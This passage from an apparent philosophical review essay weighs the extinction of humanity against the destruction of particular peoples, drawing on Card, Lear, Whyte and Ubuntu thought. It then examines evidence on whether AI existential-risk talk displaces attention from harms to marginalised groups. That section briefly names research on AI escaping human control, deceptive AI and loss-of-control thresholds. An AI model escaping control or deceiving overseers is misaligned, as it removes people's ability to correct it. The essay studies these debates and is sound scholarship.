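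Gajdos and colleagues come close to this problem. They argue that individual risks and death tolls leave out how many others a person dies with, although few people would want to die alone. They propose recording each person's chance of dying with any given number of others. In the world of ten peoples, this does not distinguish the two disasters, because every victim dies with 999,999 others in either one. The measure depends on how many others die with a person but not on who they are. Like most researchers in the field, Gajdos and colleagues assume a homogeneous society, in which people differ only in their exposure to risk. They accept that this is unsuitable where group membership matters.

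Other researchers have dropped the assumption. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (Fishburn and Straffin, 1989) drew attention to a form of "dispersive equity", and *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* (Fishburn and Sarin, 1991) developed measures of how deaths are distributed across groups. A simple measure of this kind takes the square root of the share of each people that survives and averages the results. If there are ten peoples, losing a tenth of each gives a score of 0.95, and losing one entirely gives 0.90. The measure can therefore distinguish the two disasters, but someone must first specify the groups.

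That choice matters a great deal, because sorting the same victims by month of birth would make the two disasters look almost identical again. This measure also treats the disappearance of a people as just the far end of a scale. Killing 99 percent of one people lowers the score from 1 to 0.91, and killing the rest lowers it only to 0.90. An analyst who thinks the final step is much worse has to add that judgement separately.

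It is not obvious that a measure should count deaths concentrated in one group as worse. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. He thought the family should fly together, because each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or separately, and flying together leaves almost no risk of bereavement. Stefánsson describes the opposite case, a remote village with only two doctors, where losing one would be tragic but losing both would be a catastrophe.

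By Schelling's reasoning, killing one whole people could look better than killing a tenth of every people, because fewer of the victims would leave grieving families. Anyone who finds that conclusion appalling needs to explain why the loss of a people is a harm in itself.

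## Relational accounts: harm as the breaking of ties and worlds

If a disaster that kills one whole people is worse than one that kills a tenth of every people, the number of dead cannot be the reason. Relational accounts attribute the difference to damaged ties among people, peoples, places and generations, and they count this damage as a harm in addition to the losses to each person considered alone.

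A relation, in this sense, is a lasting connection between particular parties who depend on one another and owe one another something. Examples are the bond between a parent and child, a treaty between two nations, and the link between the speakers of a language and the children who learn it from them. A relation is damaged when one party can no longer rely on the other or do its own part.

A thought experiment that changes only the ties can test whether such damage is more than a collection of separate losses. If a government moved 100 villagers, the only speakers of their language, to 100 different towns, and gave each of them a house, an income and a doctor as good as before, statistics on health and wealth would show no loss. But none of the villagers could talk to a neighbour in their own language, and their children would probably never learn it.

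An economist could reply by including conversation in each villager's well-being, which would capture the loss. This is consistent with relational accounts, since the villagers are the ones who suffer, but they do not suffer separately. If only one villager leaves, she can come back, and the other 99 can still talk to one another. Once most of them have left, there is no community to come back to, and the government could not make up for this by compensating the villagers one at a time.

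A relational account has to explain what ties make possible, as well as how many there are. Suppose a disaster strikes the ten peoples of a million members each. If it kills a tenth of every people, 81 percent of the pairs within each people survive (0.9 × 0.9). If it kills one whole people and spares the other nine, 90 percent of all such pairs survive. Someone who only counted broken ties would therefore prefer to lose a whole people, much as Schelling preferred to put the whole family on one plane.

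### Social death

In *Genocide and Social Death*, the philosopher Claudia Card (2003) argued that social death distinguishes genocide from other crimes, such as the murder of civilians. She borrowed the term from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who applied it to slaves because slave-owning societies recognised almost none of a slave's ties except the one to the master. Card thought that relationships with contemporaries and with earlier and later generations give people an identity that gives meaning to their lives. She called this social vitality and considered its destruction central to genocide, even when the killing is on a massive scale.

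It follows that a government can commit genocide without killing anyone, for example by sterilising a people or taking away its children for others to raise, both of which the Genocide Convention covers. Conversely, some mass murders are not genocide. Card thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 might be an example, because the attackers do not seem to have aimed at their victims' social death. In *Genocide is social death*, Card (2012) lists slavery, banishment, illness and even self-chosen isolation as other causes of social death.

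The philosopher Laurence Thomas, by contrast, argued that the Holocaust did not subject Jews to what Patterson called "natal alienation", the condition of people whose society forcibly prevents most of them from knowing their own traditions. He argued that American slavery did this to the descendants of Africans, but that the central traditions of Judaism survived the Holocaust. Card replied that it also matters whether the victims could keep their ties to those traditions. The last survivor of a Polish village might remember its customs but have nobody left to practise them with. Many survivors had lost their families, their villages, and the libraries and synagogues that held a community's memories. Some children who had lived in hiding among Christians learned only later, if at all, that they were Jewish.

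Card's reply is convincing, and it helps with the case of the ten peoples. She observes that people have vital interests that outlast their lives, and passing on a language could be one of them. If a disaster kills a tenth of every people, the dead leave others who can carry on what they cared about, but if it kills one whole people, each of the million victims loses that prospect as well as her life. This also answers Schelling, because a family that flies together leaves fewer people to grieve but nobody to finish what its members had begun.

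This explanation does not require a victim beyond the individuals. Card regarded talk of targeting groups as "convenient shorthand" for harm that people suffer because they are members. The explanation also applies to human extinction. Outsiders can sometimes preserve a dead people's songs, but after extinction nobody would be left to preserve anything. Someone with a relational view can therefore agree with Parfit that extinction would be the greater loss, while seeing the end of a people as a loss of the same kind.

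Card was writing about evil, which she defined as requiring culpable wrongdoing, so an epidemic nobody could have prevented would not count as evil. Its victims would still lose what they had hoped to pass on. She questioned the assumption that social death is less bad than physical death, but left open whether it is worse.

### What ended for the Crow

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear considered the Crow, a people who survived the end of their way of life. They lived in what is now Montana and Wyoming, and had organised much of their life around hunting buffalo and fighting neighbours such as the Sioux. By the mid-1880s hunters had almost wiped out the buffalo, the Crow had moved onto a reservation, and the United States had ended war between tribes. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, told the writer Frank Linderman that when the buffalo went away, the hearts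 of his people fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened."

Lear asks what would make that true. In battle, a Crow warrior could plant a stick in the ground to declare that he would not retreat from it. Others would honour him if he held his position and mourn him if he died there. On the reservation a young man could still push a stick into the soil, but with no battle to win or lose, the act was neither brave nor cowardly. An ordinary defeat is different, because a defeated warrior still knows what winning would have been. Lear thinks even daily tasks changed their meaning. Cooking had helped people prepare for a hunt or a fight, and now it only kept them alive.

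As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo disappeared and that a storm knocked down every tree except the home of the chickadee, a small bird that listens and learns from others. The elders took this to mean that white people would take over the country and that the Crow might keep their land by learning from them. Lear calls the attitude Plenty Coups drew from the dream "radical hope", the hope that something good will come even though one cannot yet say what a good life would be. Bostrom has a similar reason for wanting to keep humanity's options open. But Plenty Coups hoped for a future for the Crow, and the survival of other people would not have fulfilled that hope.

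The evidence is thin, as Lear recognises when he says he is exploring what the chief might have meant. Linderman was an outsider, and an old man's grief could also explain the remark. A great deal did happen afterwards, including Plenty Coups's journeys to Washington to defend Crow land. But Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, also told Linderman that she did not understand the life she was now living, which suggests that warriors were not alone in feeling a loss that a census of the survivors could not have recorded.

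### When trust runs out first

Ties between peoples can break too, and Kyle Whyte thinks this limits what anyone can now do about climate change. In climate science, a tipping point is a threshold that, once crossed, sets off a change that is hard to reverse, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Whyte (2019), in *Too late for indigenous climate justice*, argues that relations have tipping points as well. To act together both urgently and justly, societies need consent, trust, accountability and reciprocity, which take a long time to establish or repair. Colonialism, capitalism and industrialisation never established these qualities between Indigenous peoples and the societies around them. Whyte concludes that, in a certain respect, people crossed a relational tipping point before the ecological one.

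Suppose, for illustration, that governments have 15 years to prevent dangerous warming but need 40 to repair trust with an Indigenous nation. They can build dams and wind farms on its land now, without real consent, or wait for consent and act too late. To avoid both, they would have had to start repairing the relationship 25 years ago.

Whyte sometimes calls the missing qualities kinship, meaning mutual responsibility between mentor and student, between communities, or between people and animals. In Grist's *To solve the climate crisis we must first repair our relationships*, he dates the climate crisis to several hundred years ago, because the industries behind it took root in the Americas on land taken from Native people. He warns that a world with a smaller carbon footprint "could be worse for people that get left behind." VICE's *The Climate Tipping Point Nobody’s Talking About* gives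 an example from Kenya, where forest guards have repeatedly evicted the Sengwer people from their ancestral homes. Whyte told VICE that he was pessimistic about short-term remedies and that some of the damage might be permanent.

On this view, broken ties are harms in themselves and also make other disasters more likely. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk includes relational justice among the drivers of global risk that it studies. Arms control, however, suggests that enemies can sometimes cooperate with little trust. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let inspectors check that they had done so. But each had an arsenal that the other feared. An Indigenous nation facing a dam builder usually has no such power, and may have no way to check whether the builder is keeping its promises.

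Whyte's claim is therefore strongest where one party is much weaker than the other. It is also a claim about just action, since a government can cut emissions without anybody's trust. He gives no measure of where the relational threshold lies, so "tipping point" is more an analogy than a finding. Some repair does happen, as when New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 in recognition of its ties with Māori communities. But the dispute over the river had begun in the nineteenth century, which supports Whyte's view that repair is slow.

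Ties with other species can break down in a similar way. The environmental philosopher Thom van Dooren (2026) describes extinction as having a "dull edge", a long breakdown of relationships that starts well before the last animal dies and continues long after. He thinks it misleading to treat extinction as a single event that happens at that death. As India's vultures declined, people's health, livelihoods and religious practices suffered. Some Parsis could no longer follow their funeral custom of leaving the dead for vultures to eat, even though vultures still existed. Human extinction could have a dull edge too, if institutions and families fell apart long before the last person died.

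### Persons through other persons

According to a Nguni maxim from southern Africa, a person is a person through other persons. In *A Sino‐African perspective and the morality of procreation*, Cordeiro‐Rodrigues, Sun and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a West African image of two crocodile heads that share one stomach, so whatever one head eats affects the other. They infer that people have a debt to those who made them who they are, above all their parents.

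Philosophers in this tradition have written more about having children than about human extinction, but the two subjects are related. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and colleagues combine African and Confucian ideas to argue that having children is sometimes the best way to repay one's parents, because grandchildren can give old people company and a sense of purpose. They do not claim that anyone has a duty to have children. Kirk Lougheed reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that any version of African communitarianism should accept David Benatar's misanthropic argument, which holds that having children is usually wrong because of the harm they will go on to do. If everyone acted on that argument, humanity would die out. Lougheed finds his conclusion highly surprising, given the importance of procreation in Indigenous African worldviews.

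Their disagreement shows that relational premises do not settle whether extinction would be bad. A duty to one's parents is a weak basis for opposing extinction, since people whose parents have died would have nobody living to whom they owed it. A longer chain of generations gives a stronger reason to oppose it. In a 2012 article, the South African philosopher Kevin Behrens drew on the idea that people owe gratitude to ancestors who preserved the land for them, and can express it by preserving the land for their own descendants. They could not do this if nobody came after them.

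In *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, Nyamudo (2026) uses Ubuntu, the ethic associated with the Nguni maxim, to defend the worth of people who do not yet exist. He also asks what the state and the poor each owe them, a question that Bostrom's total of future lives does not help to answer.

Behrens, in *An African account of the moral obligation to preserve biodiversity*, points out that environmental ethicists have struggled to explain why we might have obligations to a species as well as to the animals in it, and he looks to African thought for an answer. But not every African relational theory easily supplies one. According to Mofolo, in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, Metz's theory requires people to foster communal relationships and to respect beings capable of them. This explains well why it is wrong to exclude or kill someone. But because the capacities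 belong to individuals, the theory needs a further step to explain what else disappears with the last member of a species or a people.

### Relational reasons to save everyone

Relational arguments can also support concern for humanity as a whole. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine living a full life but knowing that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their death. In another version, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no one is born. Scheffler expected many people to lose interest in things they now value, such as searching for a cure for cancer or reforming society. Knowing that everyone now alive will die has no such effect, so he concluded that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

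Scheffler's argument gives a cancer researcher much more reason to care about the next few centuries than about the next billion years, because she needs successors and patients, but not 10^16 of them. The argument is also partly a prediction about how people would feel, and nobody has been able to test it.

Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, notes that many commentators think people could find enough meaning in advancing their own good and that of their loved ones. A nurse in an infertile world would still have patients to care for. Metz defends Scheffler's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that our attachment to humanity matters rather than our contribution to its future. This extends the argument to people who have no long-term projects, but it raises the question of what they are attached to. A poet who writes in a language that children no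 longer learn already lives in something like Scheffler's infertile world, although billions of strangers will outlive her. If the argument gives us reason to protect humanity, it gives her a similar reason to protect her people's language.

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing human extinction would wrong our forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, even if everyone freely agreed to have no more children. Extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile, and they argue that people who benefit from a sacrifice take on a duty to make good use of it.

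Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier who died in 1944 to free Europe gave several generations freer lives, and they would still have had those lives if humanity ended tomorrow. To show that extinction made his death less worthwhile, one would have to count the good lives that never came about. She objects that this assumes people benefit from coming into existence, which Kaczmarek and Beard have not established.

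Her objection is serious but less damaging where our forebears left something unfinished. People who worked to abolish slavery or nuclear weapons wanted the work to continue until it succeeded, and extinction would prevent that. Many people also made sacrifices for the future of a particular group. A woman who secretly taught her grandchildren songs that missionaries had forbidden did so for her people, and the survival of humanity in general would not honour what she did. So if Kaczmarek and Beard's argument works, we have obligations to protect peoples as well as the species.

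### Which ties deserve protection

Relations are hard to rank. Suppose that during an epidemic a government has enough vaccine either for 1,000 people who are the last speakers of a language or for 5,000 people in a large city. Counting lives clearly favours the city, while a relational account shows only that each choice would bring a different loss. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and colleagues report that some Afro-communitarian philosophers do offer a ranking, in which closer relationships create stronger duties. This may help a daughter decide whom to look after, but it does not help a health minister who has no close tie to either group, and a rich country could use it to excuse hoarding vaccine.

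The best reply is that a relational account need not produce a single score. It can impose conditions on how people decide, such as requiring consent before anyone floods a valley. It can also require them to report the loss of a people separately, so that a large total does not conceal it. The minister may still save the 5,000, but she would know what she had given up and might look harder for a way to save both. Relational accounts are therefore better at identifying losses than at choosing between them, which somebody has to do when supplies are short.

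Another objection is that some ties ought to end, such as those between master and slave or among men who go out together to kill their neighbours. Tirrell (2016), in *Perpetrators and Social Death*, considers Card's idea of social vitality alongside the testimony of people who committed genocide. If social vitality were always good, a close-knit gang of killers would have something worth protecting. The Crow case raises the same problem, because planting a stick in battle gave a warrior's life meaning but depended on war with the Sioux, whose families had reason to welcome peace.

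This criticism applies to Ubuntu too. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes how Mensah and van Wynsberghe examine Ubuntu's internal limits from an African feminist standpoint.

Whyte's list of qualities suggests an answer. Slavery lacks consent, accountability and reciprocity, so ending it repairs relations more than it breaks them. But not every good tie requires consent, because a child does not consent to her parents or her first language. A better test is whether the people in a relationship can question it, change it and, as adults, leave. It also matters how a bad tie ends. The Crow and the Sioux could have made peace and worked out for themselves what courage would mean afterwards. Instead, the United States ended their wars and took most of their land, which destroyed much that nobody had reason to condemn.

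### Peoples as abstractions

Critics who object to treating humanity as a single subject can make the same mistake about a particular people. Lear based much of his account of the Crow on the words of one chief, and other Crow may have seen the end of the buffalo differently. Talk of "African ethics" carries a similar risk on a larger scale. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* (2024) criticises the portrayal of Africa as a place with little theory, where relational ontology, the view that relations make things what they are, is the only idea worth mentioning. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and colleagues are careful not to claim to represent all Afro-communitarians or Confucians.

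Card's idea of shorthand provides the best reply. A claim that a people has suffered means that many individuals have lost ties they had as members of it. Whoever makes the claim should be able to say who lost what, and should allow for members who lost little or were glad of the change. Many peoples also have councils, courts or elections through which members can argue and then accept or refuse an agreement. Humanity as a whole has very few such institutions, so it is usually easier to find out what a people wants than what humanity wants. The difference is one of degree, because some peoples have no such institutions and those that do can ignore their minorities.

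By the same standard, a speaker can call humanity the victim of extinction, because she could describe the loss person by person, but she can't say that humanity chose to build the hydrogen bomb.

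## Does talk of humanity displace harm to particular groups? Evidence from AI

Calling humanity the victim of extinction can be accurate and still do harm if it leads people to pay less attention to groups that are already suffering. Critics say existential risk research in general has this effect, but most attempts to measure it concern artificial intelligence.

The dispute is mainly between two research communities. AI safety researchers try to stop highly capable systems from escaping human control, pursuing the wrong goals or helping people build weapons. AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. In 2023 an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues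 cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro (2026), who quote him in *Whose Safety?*, think this way of ranking dangers has pushed racism off the agenda. Tegmark's remark is true, but it doesn't justify neglecting surveillance while people are still alive.

Talk of extinction could draw attention away from other harms among the public, in research, or in the rules that companies and governments write. We can't infer much about one of these from evidence about another, because a voter can worry about many harms at once, while a laboratory can hire only a limited number of researchers.

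### Public attention

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

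They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

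| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
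| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction came to see AI as more capable of causing it, but their concern about immediate harm did not reliably fall. In the June experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

Only the May result for impact points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points around the June result, so the true effect could range from a drop of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one remains possible.

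Reading five headlines is also very different from living through years of news coverage. Because participants rated each harm separately, they could give high ratings to all of them, whereas someone with only one afternoon to volunteer or one donation to make has to choose between them.

A more basic limitation for critics of the unified-humanity framing is that Hoes and Gilardi compared harms now with harms later, not harm to particular groups with harm to everyone. Their immediate harms included biased decisions, but also misinformation and job losses, which could affect almost anybody. A white accountant who fears for her own job would count as concerned about immediate harm, even if she had never thought about facial recognition systems that misidentify Black people.

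Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction from AI have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the harm could affect people's own daily lives, such as unemployment, damaged relationships or poor mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction holds too little public attention to displace much else. But messages that work by making people fear for themselves may do little to raise concern about harm to a minority that most of them do not belong to.

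One forum post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cites Hoes's research as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments support her claim, but they did not examine what researchers study or what governments regulate.

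### Research agendas

Displacement is harder to define in research. Suppose a foundation gives 10 million dollars a year to AI ethics, then doubles its budget and gives all the new money to AI safety. Ethics researchers receive as much as before, but their share of the budget has fallen from 100 to 50 percent. Whether safety displaced ethics depends on what the foundation would otherwise have done with the new money, and nobody can observe that.

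Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten AI conferences, three of which specialise in ethics. A language model sorted the papers into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning, then coded the ethics and safety papers in more detail. Silva and Oduro began from Wynter's thesis that one idea of the human is treated as if it described the whole species. They predicted that racial harm would stay outside safety research, and stated which results would prove them wrong.

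| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all papers in 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, although ethics papers had increased from 318 to 1,213 a year and their share of all papers had stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year, or from about 2.4 to 3.4 in every thousand conference papers. The best evidence of displacement comes from the seven conferences that do not specialise in ethics, where the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025 and the safety share had risen to 6.4 percent. But the ethics share at these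 conferences might have fallen even without the growth in safety research, because language models created a great deal of new technical work of every kind.

The contrast in content is much starker. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and 6 of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. But part of this contrast follows from the definitions. The model gave each paper a single class, and Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, including discrimination, so we would expect most ethics abstracts to mention such harm. Papers on social bias in language models were also classed as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem. The coding rules did not count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing AI from killing everyone could be among the 89 percent that mention no such harm.

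Silva and Oduro acknowledge that research on race counts as ethics under their definitions, and they offer three measures that they consider independent of the classes. One is how often safety papers mention race, but this does depend on the classes, because the model had already classified most papers on racial bias as something other than safety.

Their evidence on vocabulary and place of publication is better. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety, and 55 percent appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5 percent of all the papers. This is solid evidence that research on race is concentrated in a few places, because where a paper appeared is a matter of record. It is weaker evidence that safety research caused this concentration, since a conference founded to study fairness would attract such papers anyway.

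The coding is a smaller worry, though it missed any discussion of race that appeared only in the body of a paper. For 85 percent of papers, a second language model agreed with the original model about whether the abstract mentioned social harm. One author checked the disagreements on all the main labels by hand and sided with the original model in 73 percent of them. Nobody checked for mistakes that both models made. Still, coding errors of this size could hardly produce a gap between 11 and 78 percent.

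One of Silva and Oduro's results complicates the charge that talk of humanity drives out other concerns. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, dealt mainly with deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods of controlling AI or biological risk. The largest group by far, with 761 papers, studied what happens inside models. Most published safety research is engineering that barely addresses either extinction or racism. This need not be hypocrisy, since engineering research can help prevent a disaster without mentioning it. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers may discuss catastrophe more. But a field that wins support by promising to protect humanity, and then mostly studies models, has not shown that its work protects anyone in particular.

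Their most persuasive evidence doesn't depend on how they counted. Several papers in the collection found that safety measures, such as training models to avoid toxic language and building filters to detect hate speech, can themselves harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter might, for example, mistake ordinary phrases in that dialect for abuse and block the people who use them. The researchers presented these results as ethics, so an engineer who read only safety papers could miss the harm her own filter was doing. Someone using a distributional account would ask whom a protective measure harms as well as whom it protects, and in these cases the answer would change how they built the filter.

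Silva and Oduro offer a historical reason for the silence about race. They follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics movement and its ranking of people by intelligence. A count of abstracts cannot test this, because an ordinary division of labour would produce the same pattern, much as heart specialists rarely write about cancer. To tell the explanations apart, someone would need to know how funders and conference reviewers treat safety researchers who propose work on race.

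Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences and mapped the collaborations among 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. The connections between the camps depended on a small number of people and papers. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of these connections, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the same-camp share of collaborations rose to about 90 percent.

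The camps are less separate than these figures suggest, because 51 percent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller found a divide, as did Silva and Oduro, but Roytburg and Miller defined safety much more broadly. Of the papers in both datasets that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 percent that way.

A divide between researchers does not by itself show displacement. Researchers who rarely work together may compete for the same grants, but they are not obviously competing for the same staff. Roytburg and Miller report complaints from both sides. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people who are suffering now and postpones justice until the danger has passed. Some engineers reply that they can't tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model.

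Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the academic literature on AI as an existential risk. They searched two databases in September 2024, found 188 different publications and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none discussed the conditions that any powerful AI would depend on, such as investment, access to chips, data centres or the political climate. They mostly described AI as an independent agent whose abilities kept growing. Thorstad was an exception, pointing out that the physical limits of chip-making could slow this growth. Another paper compared uncontrollable AI to the market economy, in which companies already manipulate individuals better than any person could.

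This omission concerns humanity as the cause of danger more than as its victim. If AI seems to develop by itself, readers have no reason to ask which companies built it, who paid for it or who could have stopped it. The review predates the events of 2026 and covers only journals and similar publications, although much of the debate takes place in books and blogs.

Bareis and colleagues also claim that any resources devoted to one possible future must be taken from another concern, because politicians and the public have limited attention. They did not test this. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the claim when applied to individuals' worries, though it may well hold for time in parliament.

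### Company rules and government policy

Companies that build the most powerful AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if a model acquires them. A company might promise to add certain safeguards before releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on loss of control. Most contain no threshold for racial harm, so a model could systematically disadvantage Black applicants for jobs or housing without triggering any of the promised safeguards.

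They identify two exceptions. The chip-maker Nvidia covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, includes discriminatory outcomes and other harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.

A critic of the unified-humanity framing has to show that people could have drawn the categories differently and that doing so would change what they do. Nvidia and Cohere did draw them differently, and in Nvidia's case this leads to a specific action. Other developers therefore cannot easily argue that discrimination doesn't fit into a safety framework.

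Companies could argue that racial harm belongs outside their frameworks, since many countries already prohibit discrimination in hiring and housing, and a company may test for bias under other policies. Leaving racial harm out of one document doesn't prove that a company ignores it. But if the frameworks determine which tests a company must pass before it releases a model, a harm that appears only in another policy may carry less weight. To find out, someone would have to compare how often each kind of test has delayed or changed a release.

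Governments face a similar charge. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that the British AI Safety Summit of 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process gave speculative catastrophes priority over documented harms, leaving a "visibility gap". To fill it, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, many of which fall hardest on marginalised communities. Their review shows that officials had plenty of evidence about present harms, but not that they would have acted on it if nobody had mentioned extinction.

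There is some evidence that warnings of extinction have influenced policymakers. Bareis and colleagues note that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. An organisation behind that warning also helped draft a Californian bill on catastrophic harm from advanced models. But the governor rejected the bill, and *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate issues.

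*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' frequent claim that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention from present harms. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear, since people put more money into AI after seeing what it could do and then began to worry about where it was heading. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, critics would still have to show that investors' enthusiasm made regulators neglect discrimination. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, though they could do so without mentioning extinction.

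Nobody seems to have measured displacement in policy as directly as Hoes and Gilardi measured it in opinion. One could count the laws, inspections and fines that deal with discriminatory AI before and after 2023, and compare countries where politicians talked a lot about extinction with those where they did not. Until someone does this, the claim that governments neglected particular groups because they feared for humanity is plausible but unproven.

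### Can people address both?

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues give the fullest ethical version of the charge in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). They argue that because existential risk makes good headlines, it gets more weight than it deserves and diverts attention from immediate threats. They also see a conflict of interest when AI executives lead the debate, a worry that applies to the Security Council briefing too.

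Jecker and colleagues give examples of harms they think are being dismissed. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 suggested different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They also cite a 2018 estimate that an average American household could produce a data point every six seconds, while one in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people lacked internet access, produced none. Developers who train systems on such data will know little about Mozambicans, so an AI doctor might serve them badly even if nobody intended it.

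Their evidence that these problems have lost attention is weaker. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about AI tools in research, in which 58 percent said the tools could entrench bias. They use it to show that present harms trouble many people, but it also suggests that warnings of extinction, which were widely reported that year, had not distracted those scientists.

Jecker and colleagues propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, including pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Their position is close to one of the main replies to the charge of displacement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

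This reply is hard to dispute as advice to an individual. It is less helpful to a funder with one grant to give or a minister with time for one bill, who could agree that both problems matter and still choose the same one every year. The reply shows that the two concerns are compatible, but whether people act on both depends on how they divide money and time.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now could make other existential risks worse. If AI-generated falsehoods weakened trust in health officials, for example, a later pandemic could be deadlier. Work on the present problem would then also protect everyone in the future, so there would be less need to choose between addressing present harms and future risks.

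This argument has a drawback for the groups that critics have in mind. It gives someone who cares only about existential risk a reason to reduce present harm only when that harm endangers humanity. A biased diagnostic tool that fails a few thousand patients probably does not endanger humanity, so the argument would give it no priority, and the patients would still need someone to object on their behalf.

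Moving money from safety to ethics would not guarantee attention to particular groups, because people who talk about "society" in the present can overlook them as easily as people who talk about "humanity" in the future. Jecker and colleagues cite a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which no African or South American country was represented. In Silva and Oduro's collection, fewer than 2 percent of ethics papers name Black communities, and more than half of the papers focused on race do not specify which groups they mean. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that a focus on immediate harms can miss the global South just as a focus on extinction can. For instance, misinformation had affected politics in Kenya before modern language models existed.

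### Speculation and displacement

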